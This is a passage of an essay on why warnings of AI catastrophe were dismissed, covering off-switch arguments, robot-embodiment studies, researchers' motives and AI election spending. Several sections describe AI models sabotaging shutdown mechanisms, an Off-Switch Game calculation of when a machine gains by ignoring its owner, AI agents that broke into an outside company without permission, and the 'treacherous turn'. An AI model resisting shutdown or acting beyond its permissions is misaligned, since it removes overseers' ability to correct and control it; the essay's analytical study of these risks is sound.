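A better objection is that an AI system would still need people after a takeover. People repair power lines, make computer chips and replace broken cooling pumps. If the system killed everyone before robots could do this work, it would lose its electricity and stop. It would therefore have a reason to keep people alive, at least until it had enough robots. This objection seriously weakens stories in which software wipes out humanity in an afternoon, but it does much less to weaken the other half of the warning, that people could permanently lose control. A technician who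 maintains a data centre for a salary rarely needs to know who is really giving the orders. Companies are also building robots, so a system that started without any would not have to invent them.

Much of the public already accepts that software can do harm. In the ABC News poll, more than twice as many people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems as saw a high risk of human extinction, perhaps because many doubted that hacking could lead to extinction. In Quinnipiac's poll, a majority feared human misuse of AI more than AI acting by itself. They may assume that software needs a person to direct it, or they may just have more experience of dangerous people.

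### Whether people can always switch it off

Every computer needs electricity, and people control the supply. Even Turing, who expected machines to take control, mentioned in his BBC talk of May 1951 that people might keep them subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. The argument is correct for nearly every AI system so far. Developers stop programs many times a day, and nothing prevents them.

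As Wiener warned, though, people may realise what a machine is doing too late to stop it. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives a timeline of the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. For nine days after the attack began, the people best placed to stop the agents didn't know they had a reason to. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it knew, so the ability to stop them was still worth having.

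They would also have to find every copy. Conficker, a simple computer worm with no ability to plan, began to spread in November 2008 and infected millions of machines. Security experts from many companies worked together and took over the addresses it used to get instructions. Six years later it was still on hundreds of thousands of computers, because their owners hadn't noticed or didn't care.

A leading AI model could not hide as easily, because it is an enormous file that runs well only on expensive chips, and most of those chips are in a limited number of data centres. Governments know where most of the large data centres are. This is probably the best argument that an off switch would work. The argument weakens as developers find ways to run capable models on cheaper hardware, and it does not apply to models that companies publish for anyone to download, since nobody can recall those.

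People may also be unwilling to use the switch. Suppose a hospital relies on an AI system to schedule operations and check prescriptions, and an engineer suspects the system is behaving strangely. Turning it off will certainly delay some patients' treatment, while leaving it on might cause a disaster. Many managers would ask for more evidence, and a persuasive system could give them reasons to wait.

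The hardest case is a system that prevents people from switching it off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues analysed this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which models a machine that can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let its owner decide. Suppose the machine estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Carrying out the plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits, an owner who knows what she wants will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. A machine whose only goal is to do what its owner wants will therefore not disable the switch.

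The result depends on the machine's uncertainty, because a machine that is sure its plan is good gains nothing by waiting. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*. Once she is wrong more than 40% of the time, this falls below 2, and the machine does better by ignoring her. The calculation also assumes that the machine is trying to give its owner what she wants. Bostrom's paper-clip machine has no reason to consult anybody, because its only goal is to make paper clips. People can rely on the off switch only if the machine already has the right goal, so the switch cannot replace the work of giving it one.

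Tests of real systems are harder to interpret. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI, reported that some language models had sabotaged a mechanism that was about to shut them down during a set of tasks. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined a similar test and concluded that the model had received conflicting instructions, to finish its tasks and to allow the shutdown. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the model complied. That is reassuring about the model's motives, but people do give computers conflicting instructions, so a model could still interfere with a shutdown in practice.

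### Experiments with robots and software

The arguments so far concern whether a disembodied AI would be dangerous. The third explanation also assumes that people take a machine less seriously when it has no body. Researchers who study how people interact with robots have collected some evidence on this.

Wright (2021), in *Anthropomorphic interactions with a robot and robot-like agent*, summarises an experiment in which Sara Kiesler and colleagues had people discuss basic health habits with a robot in the room, the same robot projected on a screen, a software agent on a nearby laptop, or a software agent on a large screen farther away. People engaged much more with the robot in the room and rated it highest on traits such as trustworthiness and competence. But they told the robot less about their health than they told the software, which they treated more like an administrative procedure.

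This gives the explanation some support, since a body made the machine more impressive and people seemed less guarded when it had none. But a patient may report her drinking on an online form and not to a doctor because she is embarrassed, not because she considers the doctor more dangerous.

Later research casts doubt on whether physical presence matters much. In *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (2025), Esterwood, Guan and colleagues reviewed 34 studies comparing a robot in the room with the same type of robot on a screen or in virtual reality. They found no significant difference in how human-like people thought the robot was, how strongly they felt that somebody was there, or how engaged they were. An earlier review by Roesler and colleagues had found that physical robots had a stronger effect when researchers measured behaviour rather than relying on people's own reports.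 Esterwood and colleagues could not confirm this for engagement.

The results varied widely from study to study, so a body may matter in some situations and not others. The samples were also small. For the feeling that somebody was there, the analysis covered 376 people, and the plausible range for the average correlation ran from −0.41 to 0.16, wide enough to include a sizeable effect. More importantly for the warning about AI, a robot on a screen still has a visible body, so the review's comparison of two ways of showing people a robot did not test how people respond to a program on a server.

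Andrea Grundke, whose later experiments with Appel and Stein used the robot Ellix, came closer to the right comparison in *Head and Heart* (2023). She tested whether people feel that a machine threatens their status when it outperforms them. In her first experiment, 104 German students worked on 40 word puzzles alongside NAO, a small humanoid robot they saw over Zoom because of the pandemic. The students were told that whoever contributed more would have a better chance of winning €25. Grundke decided in advance what result to tell each student, however well they had done. In the second experiment, 589 Germans did similar puzzles online alongside what they thought was an AI system without a body. In both experiments, people then rated statements such as "Soon, this robot will have higher status at work than I will have" from 1 to 7.

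| Machine | Participants | Average threat when told the person did better | Average threat when told the machine did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAO, a robot | 104 | 2.56 | 3.64 |
| AI system without a body | 589 | 2.39 | 2.96 |

Losing to either machine made people feel more threatened, so a machine doesn't need a body to have this effect. The effect was about twice as large for the robot as for the software (effect sizes of 0.89 and 0.40). Grundke suggested that people may have found it harder to imagine working with an AI system that had no body, which roughly fits the third explanation. However, she did not randomly assign people to the robot or the software. The robot group were students with an average age of 22, while the software group was older and more varied, did different puzzles and never had a live conversation with anyone. Any of these differences could have changed the result.

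The people who felt more threatened were also more willing to work with the machine again, apparently because they thought it was useful. Feeling threatened therefore did not make them want to avoid it, let alone stop anyone from building it.

These experiments measured engagement, trust, disclosure and status, but not how likely people thought a machine was to cause a catastrophe. A person could score high or low on all four measures and still think human extinction impossible. To test the third explanation directly, researchers would have to describe an AI system with a fixed list of abilities, tell half the participants that it controlled a robot and the other half that it was only software, and ask everyone for the probability of a disaster. If the software group gave lower answers, the researchers could then explain to some of them how a program can use money and networks. If that closed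 the gap, people had underestimated what software can do. If it didn't, the missing body would be affecting their judgement in some other way.

### Gods and other powers without bodies

Religion is strong evidence that people can take a bodiless mind seriously. Believers in many cultures have feared gods, ghosts and demons that nobody can see or touch, and have given up food, money and sometimes their lives to please them.

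*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, 2007), one of the best-known studies of how people perceive minds, included such a case. More than 2,000 people compared 13 characters online, among them a baby, a dog, an adult, God and a robot called Kismet. They judged which of two characters was more capable of feeling pain, planning, remembering and so on. Their answers fell along two dimensions, which the researchers named "experience" (feelings such as hunger and fear) and "agency" (abilities such as planning and self-control).

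God received the highest score for agency, above adult humans, and a very low score for experience. The robot Kismet had a mechanical head with moving eyes and ears, yet scored well below the adults for agency. A superintelligent system that planned extremely well and felt nothing would closely resemble God on these two dimensions. People can evidently imagine such a mind, so the lack of a body can't be the obstacle.

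The third explanation has two reasonable defences. One is that people may implicitly imagine God with a body. In 1996 the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil had students read stories about God and then recall them. The students said they believed God could be everywhere and do any number of things at once, but they tended to remember him finishing one task before starting another, as a person would have to. Perhaps people who fear spirits also picture something with a location and hands.

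The other defence is that believers think a god can act on the world directly, and they don't need an explanation of how a god who made the sea could part it. People know that a program runs on a machine that somebody built and plugged in, so they want to know how it could cause a catastrophe, and a warning that doesn't explain this sounds like magic. People also usually learn to believe in gods from parents and neighbours, while for decades the warning about AI came from a few mathematicians and science-fiction writers.

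These defences preserve part of the explanation, but they make it less about bodies. People's experience with software may matter more. Someone who has closed frozen programs and restarted a laptop hundreds of times has learned that software is clumsy and that users can stop it when they want. People have no such experience with gods. Turing made the same point about people who judge all machines by the ones they know.

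Other everyday fears also depend more on experience than on whether the thing feared has a body. Almost nobody is afraid of a robot vacuum cleaner, even though it has a body, while companies pay for protection against computer viruses, which have none. The chemist who trusts computers as she trusts her dishwasher can't be basing that trust on the lack of a body either, since a dishwasher has one.

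## Fourth explanation: interests, careers and politics

According to the fourth explanation, people dismissed the warning because they had too much to lose by believing it. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which people look harder for flaws in arguments they dislike than in ones they welcome. The chemist who trusts computers as she trusts her dishwasher would lose nothing by changing her mind, but an AI researcher who came to believe the warning would have to ask whether his life's work was dangerous, and might lose his colleagues' respect if he said so.

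Critics of the warning make the same charge against the people who issue it, some of whom run AI companies.

### Bengio on his own change of mind

Yoshua Bengio has described motivated reasoning in himself. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before its 2019 publication. He understood the argument that machines might pursue the wrong goals but still felt good about his research, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe. He had worked on AI since 1986 and had built his identity around the idea that it was useful to humanity. In an interview that PauseAI quotes, he said he hadn't wanted to think about the danger too much, and suspected the same of others. He told TIME the experience was like believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing you had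 been building a bomb.

He also had reasons unrelated to protecting himself. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened, and he expected later ones to work so differently that nobody could design safety measures for them yet. Andrew Ng had argued much the same in 2015, and someone with no stake in AI could have agreed.

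When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was impressed, and by the following year he was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He changed his mind even though his career depended on AI as much as ever and he had spent over two years on a method that might remove one of its remaining weaknesses. His motive evidently did not stop him from responding to evidence, but it may have affected what he chose to read. He studied AI safety closely only after ChatGPT, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable, which had also been true in 2019.

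Bengio wrote this account after he changed his mind, and people are often wrong about why they used to believe something. He may also be too hard on his former self. His description of the reassuring arguments is more reliable than his explanation of why he believed them, because he and his colleagues had made those arguments in public.

### Broken promises and outsiders

The AI researcher David Krueger attributes the dismissal more to the history of the field than to guilt. In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 article for *New Scientist*, he says he knew the arguments about dangerous AI before 2012 but assumed researchers had good reasons not to worry. After ten years among them, he decided the main reasons were "cultural and historical". Several waves of excitement about AI had come to nothing, so most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, and worked on narrower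 tasks such as self-driving cars.

Failure had also cost AI researchers funding. In 1973, a year after Michie's meeting on Lake Como, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report on AI, and Britain's Science Research Council sharply cut its support for the field. That probably helps to explain why Michie could not pay for a second conference. Enthusiasm rose and collapsed again in the 1980s. After that, a researcher who mentioned human-level machines, even to warn about them, reminded funders of the field's broken promises. But those broken promises were also evidence that AI was hard to build. A researcher who doubted the warning for that reason was learning from experience, even if her doubt also improved her chances of getting a grant.

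The people who kept giving the warning were easy to look down on. Vinge wrote science fiction, Bostrom was a philosopher, and Yudkowsky had no degree. Krueger says researchers were too quick to treat such outsiders as ignorant, though in his experience the researchers often didn't know the arguments themselves. The criticism continued after prominent scientists had joined in the warnings. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how society assesses extreme risks, cites a 2023 *Washington Post* piece in which critics thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". Agreeing with people who had this reputation was risky. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune as saying that it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective" to admit to being worried.

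A scientist may also stay quiet because of a professional standard. Bengio cites the physicist Leo Szilard, who recalled that he and Enrico Fermi had both tried to be conservative about the nuclear chain reaction in 1939. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions. Fermi's rule suits scientific papers because it stops researchers from claiming what they can't support, but it works badly for a danger that nobody can safely test.

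Anonymous surveys suggest that reputation affected what researchers said more than what they thought. Many respondents to Michie's 1972 survey and AI Impacts' 2016 survey took the danger seriously in private, but few said so publicly. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement on extinction. CAIS's *Statement on AI Risk* web page says that the most severe risks can be "difficult to voice" and that the statement was meant to show experts how many others shared their concern. According to Goudarzi (2023), more than 350 people signed at first, including Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's AI.

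Respectable warners have the different problem of sounding too calm. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) observes that Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of the chance of human extinction in the tone of someone sharing a fun fact. Wennerberg writes that he would be out of his mind with fear if he believed that. Nobody doubts the sincerity of the Stop AI protesters arrested for chaining themselves to OpenAI's gates, but he thinks they seem slightly mad. This is one blogger's impression. If it is common, listeners will find a reason to discount the warning whether the speaker is calm or alarmed.

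### From tobacco to super PACs

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, asked whether doubt about superintelligence might become a political tool, as doubt about the harm of smoking had. From the 1950s, the tobacco industry promoted doubt that smoking caused cancer, to prevent regulation of cigarettes. Other industries later did the same with acid rain and global warming. Their audience was officials and the public, so they did not have to convince scientists.

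Baum distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand a subject better, from politicised scepticism, which people express in public to achieve something else. One person can have both motives, and politicised doubt may still be correct. In 2018 he found only hints of politicised scepticism. Some academics seemed to be protecting their field's funding, and executives such as Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had reasons to fear regulation. Baum also suspected Pinker of defending a broader story about human progress, but admitted that nobody had documented Pinker's motives. He found no advertising campaigns and few personal attacks, although the ITIF had already given "alarmists" its Luddite prize. He cited a survey of 45 projects to build AGI, in which only two dismissed concern about the risks.

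Baum expected this to change if regulation threatened profits. He thought doubt about superintelligence could be even more effective than doubt about tobacco, because nobody can settle the question by experiment in advance and many of the experts are building the technology, as if the agronomists who grew tobacco had also been the scientists studying cancer. Some of the companies also control what people read online. But he thought companies might instead express concern to look responsible, as polluters do when they advertise their concern for the environment.

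By 2025 several American states were considering or passing AI laws, and the industry began spending heavily on elections. That August, the industry's supporters launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that it had $125 million from donors including Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes one affiliate for supporting Democrats, another for Republicans, and a nonprofit arm that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

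The network's first major target was Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, who was running for Congress. It spent $8 million against him, and he lost his primary in June 2026 even though Public First, a rival group that wants stricter rules, spent $15 million to help him. Sacha Haworth, who runs a group critical of technology companies, said Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into leaving AI safety alone, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

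If so, it had limited success. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that it spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 candidates won, but many were in safe seats. It spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. After the campaign against Bores, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped his plan to give a further $25 million. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks largely withdrew from general-election races.

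The money may still matter in Congress. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so opponents need far fewer votes to block a bill than supporters need to pass one.

Baum was right that companies and investors would pay to resist regulation once it threatened them, but his comparison with tobacco fits less well. The tobacco industry disputed the danger itself, whereas Leading the Future says it wants to promote "a positive, forward-looking agenda for AI innovation" and supports light national rules in place of stricter state ones. An official worried about China, for example, could put the risk of extinction at 10% and still prefer that policy. President Trump came closer to the tobacco industry's approach when he called the warnings a "hoax", but he did not offer a scientific case against them. Undisclosed donors could be funding a campaign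 of doubt that reporters haven't found, since the tobacco industry's strategy also relied partly on secrecy.

The AI industry is also divided in a way the tobacco industry was not. Scripps News reports that Public First Action, part of the network that supported Bores, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. By NDTV Profit's figures, Public First spent more than $63 million, more than its rival. The spending also came too late to explain most of the history, including why Wiener was ignored in 1960 and Good in 1965.

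### The charge that warnings are marketing

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks interests encourage the warnings rather than their dismissal. His essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine *Noema* in December 2025, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". He points out that the loudest prophets are building the machines they warn about. He argues that describing a terrible danger makes them look like the only people able to manage it. Their companies can then attract huge investments without showing ordinary profits, because the usual standards seem irrelevant to humanity's last invention. Meanwhile, he adds, the public hears less about warehouse workers whose every movement is tracked by an algorithm.

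O'Sullivan's strongest example comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees whom the company had recruited with talk of protecting humanity threatened to leave. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and within days he was back in charge. O'Sullivan concludes that companies stop talking about safety when it conflicts with profit. He may be right, but this doesn't make the warning less likely to be true. If the people whose job is to restrain an AI company can be overruled for financial reasons, a dangerous system is more likely to reach the public.

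The science writer Philip Ball made a related complaint in Prospect after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. He thought journalists had accepted the predictions because they came from people who build AI, and that the industry had spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. In the same article, the linguist Emily Bender objected that interviewers put critics in a "sceptics box" but treat industry employees as authorities, whether they predict paradise or extinction. She wanted to hear from many more kinds of expert. Bender's complaint that reporters listen only to insiders and Krueger's that AI researchers dismissed outsiders can both be right, because Krueger was describing laboratories before 2023 and Bender was describing the news in 2026.

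The charge combines three claims, and the evidence for them differs. One is that warnings advertise the product. A warning that alarms voters may well persuade investors that the product is powerful. PauseAI replies that companies rarely gain when people fear what they sell, and that AI companies said almost nothing about the risks until May 2023. The second point overlooks Altman, who wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and founded OpenAI later that year. Still, marketing might explain why a company repeats the warning, but not where it came from, since Turing, Wiener and Good gave it when there was no product to advertise.

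Another claim is that companies warn of catastrophe to get rules that suit them, as Vance suspected. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which shows that a company will pay to support regulation, but the rules would also bind Anthropic. Outsiders cannot tell from the donation alone whether Anthropic expected to profit from the rules or supported them against its own commercial interest.

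The third claim, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, is common. *Nature* published an editorial in 2023 asking people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. *Prospect* quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, on the danger of building rules around "a future fantasy". *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a 2025 paper, calls discussion of existential risk "speculative ideology". It quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, as saying that AI is "already killing us today" through unemployment, surveillance and disinformation.

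In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group saw five news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, another saw headlines about immediate harms such as bias, and a third saw headlines about benefits. A control group saw none. The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not make them rate it as less capable of causing immediate harm.

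One result did suggest that reading about catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment. People in that experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they saw.

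Experiments with five headlines can't measure the effects of years of coverage. A reader can also worry about two problems more easily than a small government office can work on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open how the warnings affect funding and regulation, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas make documented harms less visible. However, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviewed the distraction argument and found it largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns had held steady or grown alongside discussion of extinction.

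### What people gave up for their views

People on both sides can easily say things they don't believe, so what they gave up for their views is better evidence of their beliefs than what they said. Suppose the head of an AI company would warn of extinction with a probability of 90% if the danger were real, and 60% even if it were not, because the warning is good for business. A listener who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of real danger should move to about 14% after hearing the warning. If the executive were equally likely to give the warning in both cases, the listener should stay at 10%. A warning deserves more weight when the speaker loses something by giving it, because people who don't believe such a warning will seldom give it.

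Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?*. He was 75 and famous, so he risked less than a younger researcher such as Coxon, who was 27 when he left Anthropic. These resignations are hard to explain as advertising for the companies, though resigning can also attract attention to the person who does it. They are good evidence that the two men were sincere, but weaker evidence that the danger is real. Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon had published no documents and given no specific examples of leaders ignoring a loss of control, so readers had to rely on his judgement.

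A company's motives are harder to judge when it withholds a product. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would misuse it. Critics called this a publicity stunt, and OpenAI released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI lost little by the delay and gained a great deal of attention. Anthropic gave up more, if its own account is accurate. It says that it trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and took the lead with the public. If Anthropic had talked about danger only to sell its products, it would probably have released Claude first.

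Sceptics have also said things that were inconvenient for their employers. Yann LeCun called the warnings "complete B.S." while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, which suited a company that wanted to avoid regulation. But *Should we be afraid of AI?* (Ingram, 2025) reports his reason, which was that today's models are barely as smart as an animal. Meta was spending billions of dollars on such models, and someone speaking only to promote the company's interests would probably not have disparaged them.

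People can also believe the warning and still follow their interests. Clune writes in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that he takes the danger seriously, but he is helping to build such AI because he thinks somebody will invent it anyway and the benefits will probably outweigh the risks. Krueger suggests that many people would use a system with a 99% chance of making them enormously rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of killing everyone. So staying at an AI company doesn't prove that a researcher's warning is insincere.

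Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on the same methods. All three had reason to be proud of AI, but only Hinton and Bengio came to fear it. Their employers don't fully explain the difference. Bengio was at a university, Hinton spoke out when he left Google and LeCun worked for Meta, but the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the statement on extinction while running companies with as much to lose as Meta. In GZERO Media's *AI's existential risks*, an interviewer reports that Bengio thinks people exaggerate his disagreement with LeCun, which he says is partly about how soon dangerous machines will arrive.

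## The opposing view: the doubt was reasonable

Bengio and LeCun knew the same research and drew opposite conclusions, as competent people often do when the evidence is thin, whatever their motives. Sceptics say the evidence for the warning about superintelligence was thin from the start. Earlier predictions of technological doom had failed, no machine had behaved in the way people feared, and nobody had a sound method for estimating the risk. If the sceptics are right, the scientists and officials who dismissed the warning were judging a weak case on its merits, and their psychology and salaries explain very little of their decision.

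### Failed predictions

The popular fear that technology will destroy civilisation took hold just after the First World War, according to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*. Victorian intellectuals had worried about running out of coal, but the public hardly noticed. After 1918 nearly every commentator in the West feared that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation, and governments founded the League of Nations and agreed to limit their warships. Later generations expected nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution or global warming to destroy it. Anyone who had lived through several of these scares had a reason to be more sceptical of the next one before hearing the details.

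Palladium grants that each prediction has its own reasoning and needs to be evaluated separately. In 1932 T. A. Rickard, who wrote about the history of mining, warned that civilisation might die by the forces it had created. He didn't name a weapon, but thirteen years later a single bomb could destroy a city. He was right about where weapons were heading, though civilisation has survived them so far.

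AI researchers also made forecasts that failed. Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date the sentence to 1965, but Open Philanthropy dates it to 1960. It also notes that Simon expected people to keep an advantage in some jobs, such as those that depend on face-to-face contact. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 his guess for the arrival of an ultraintelligent machine was about 1994, give or take ten years.

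The most extravagant forecast appeared in *Life* magazine. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) described a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute and quoted Minsky as promising a machine that would have the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years and be a genius a few months later. Minsky vehemently denied saying this, and Open Philanthropy gives other reasons to distrust the article. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that the robot could explore the moon alone for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

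In the same article, Darrach quoted Minsky as warning that once computers got control, people might never get it back, and that "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Minsky may not have said that either. But a reader who had waited eight years for the genius machine without seeing it had a fair reason to discount a warning that apparently came from the same man.

Some of the people who gave the warning had poor forecasting records too. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022) that Yudkowsky had once predicted near-term extinction from nanotechnology and had expected his own team to be able to build AGI before 2010. Garfinkel still thought that Yudkowsky's arguments deserved serious attention. He later wrote that he should have either dropped the essay's overall claim about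 how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly.

OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 in 2019 looked like another false alarm, because no disaster followed when the company finally released the model. Although OpenAI had feared misuse rather than the end of the world, a sceptic could still ask why its next warning deserved more trust.

Most of these forecasts were about dates. Their failure is good evidence against anyone who claims to know when superintelligence will arrive, but much weaker evidence about what it would do, including whether it would be safe.

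### What survivors can count

People can only look back on predictions of extinction that failed. If 1,000 planets each developed a technology with a 10% chance of killing everyone, historians on about 900 of them would later write that the pessimists were wrong, and the other 100 would have no historians. If the risk were only 1%, about 990 planets would have such historians, and they would write the same thing. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this gap in the record an "anthropic shadow".

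Survival is still some evidence of safety, because more planets survive a safe technology than a dangerous one. But the difference is small if 990 out of 1,000 planets survive the safe technology and 900 survive the dangerous one, and a longer record adds less evidence than one might think. A species that faces five separate dangers, each with a 10% chance of wiping it out, has a 59% chance of surviving them all (0.9 to the fifth power). Several of the last century's scares could therefore have been serious even though humanity survived them.

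This selection effect applies only to disasters that leave nobody to record them. People who feared overpopulation predicted famines that would have left billions of survivors, so historians can count those predictions as failures without correcting for the effect. A technology that could kill everyone would probably also cause smaller disasters, which survivors can look for. The effect also doesn't make any particular warning more credible. If someone predicts that the moon will explode next year and kill everyone, the fact that nobody would survive to confirm the prediction is no reason to believe it.

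### No example and no mechanism

For decades, the warning relied on thought experiments. No AI system had seriously resisted its makers, mainly because none could do much. People who gave the warning also seldom described the steps by which a laboratory program could end human control.

Garfinkel examined the classic arguments more closely than most sceptics had, although he favoured more work on AI safety. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is a long interview with him. He did not blame busy people who heard the argument, suspected something was wrong with it and went back to work, but he thought it somewhat irresponsible for critics to publish articles calling it false without studying it.

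Garfinkel said that Bostrom and Yudkowsky often seemed to assume a "brain in a box" scenario. AI changes the world very little for years, and then within a day or a month somebody has a program that matches a person at almost everything. Garfinkel thought AI might instead take over a few more tasks each year. People would then see problems coming, and would first meet them in systems too weak to do much harm.

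He also doubted that human wishes are too subtle to put into a machine. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a face recognisable, yet developers have trained programs to recognise faces. Perhaps they could train programs to respect human wishes in a similar way.

Another classic argument is that most of the goals a machine could have would give it a reason to seek power, so a superintelligent machine probably would. Garfinkel compared this to predicting that aeroplanes will fly with their windows open. Of all the combinations of open and closed windows, only one has every window closed, but engineers choose that one. Knowing how people select a machine's design is more useful for predicting its goals than counting the possible designs.

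People who believed the warnings could explain the lack of examples by saying that a machine with bad goals would hide them until it was strong enough to win, which they called a "treacherous turn". Garfinkel replied that children lie a lot before they get good at it. He argued that if millions of AI systems were in use, some would likewise try to deceive people and get caught. In 2020 he could point to few examples beyond a robot gripper that had seemed to be holding an object when it wasn't. He now considered a catastrophic accident about ten times less likely than he once had. He compared himself to someone who finds gaps in a mathematical proof, which leave the theorem unproved but possibly true.

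Events have since tested Garfinkel's objections. Developers have improved AI in many steps, as he expected, and the kind of limited failure he said would come first has happened. In July 2026, AI agents that were far too weak to threaten humanity coordinated without permission and broke into an outside company, Hugging Face. AI systems have therefore behaved at least once in the way the warnings described. Garfinkel had also mentioned his colleague Eric Drexler's suggestion that future AI systems might stay narrow, with each doing one job. That looks much less likely now that one model does so many different jobs.

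Garfinkel's point about aeroplane windows, that the way people select a design matters, has held up better. OpenAI's choices about training and testing shaped what the agents did. But the attack also suggests that a company in a hurry may leave a dangerous flaw in its design. Garfinkel hoped that people who saw systems fail in confusing ways would not "plough ahead", but that depends on the companies and governments involved.

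Sceptics have also tried to specify the missing mechanism for extinction, and found it implausible. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023), identified three ways one species wipes out another: it competes for resources, hunts the other species, or changes the environment. Richards and colleagues argued that AI was doing none of these, and that it could do without people only if machines ran everything from the mines to the chip factories. They called each major step towards such an economy a "checkpoint", where people could see the danger growing and intervene. Governments building autonomous weapons of mass destruction would be another checkpoint.

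This case for waiting is better than Andrew Ng's because it specifies which events should end the wait. The events of 2025 and 2026 have hardly weakened it, since no country can run its mines, power stations and factories without people. But waiting for those events protects people only if somebody stops automating when they happen, and each step towards automation will make money for whoever takes it. People could also lose control while machines still need their labour.

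One of the essay's examples is less comforting than intended. The essay notes that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, may have helped cause a mass extinction by changing the atmosphere, which shows that a species doesn't need superior intelligence to wipe out others. The example also shows that hostility isn't necessary.

### Multiplying the premises

Many sceptics share Shermer's view that the warning depends on too many ifs. *Humanity in the Age of AI* treats two prominent warnings of 2025 as a chain, from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment, and examines each link. Multiplying the probabilities makes a long chain look weak. If someone divides the warning into six premises and gives each an even chance, the chance that all six hold is about 1.6%.

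This calculation is correct only if the premises are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't change the probability of the others. They probably aren't. If AI is easy to improve, it will become powerful sooner, developers will have less time to make it safe, and people will find it harder to stop.

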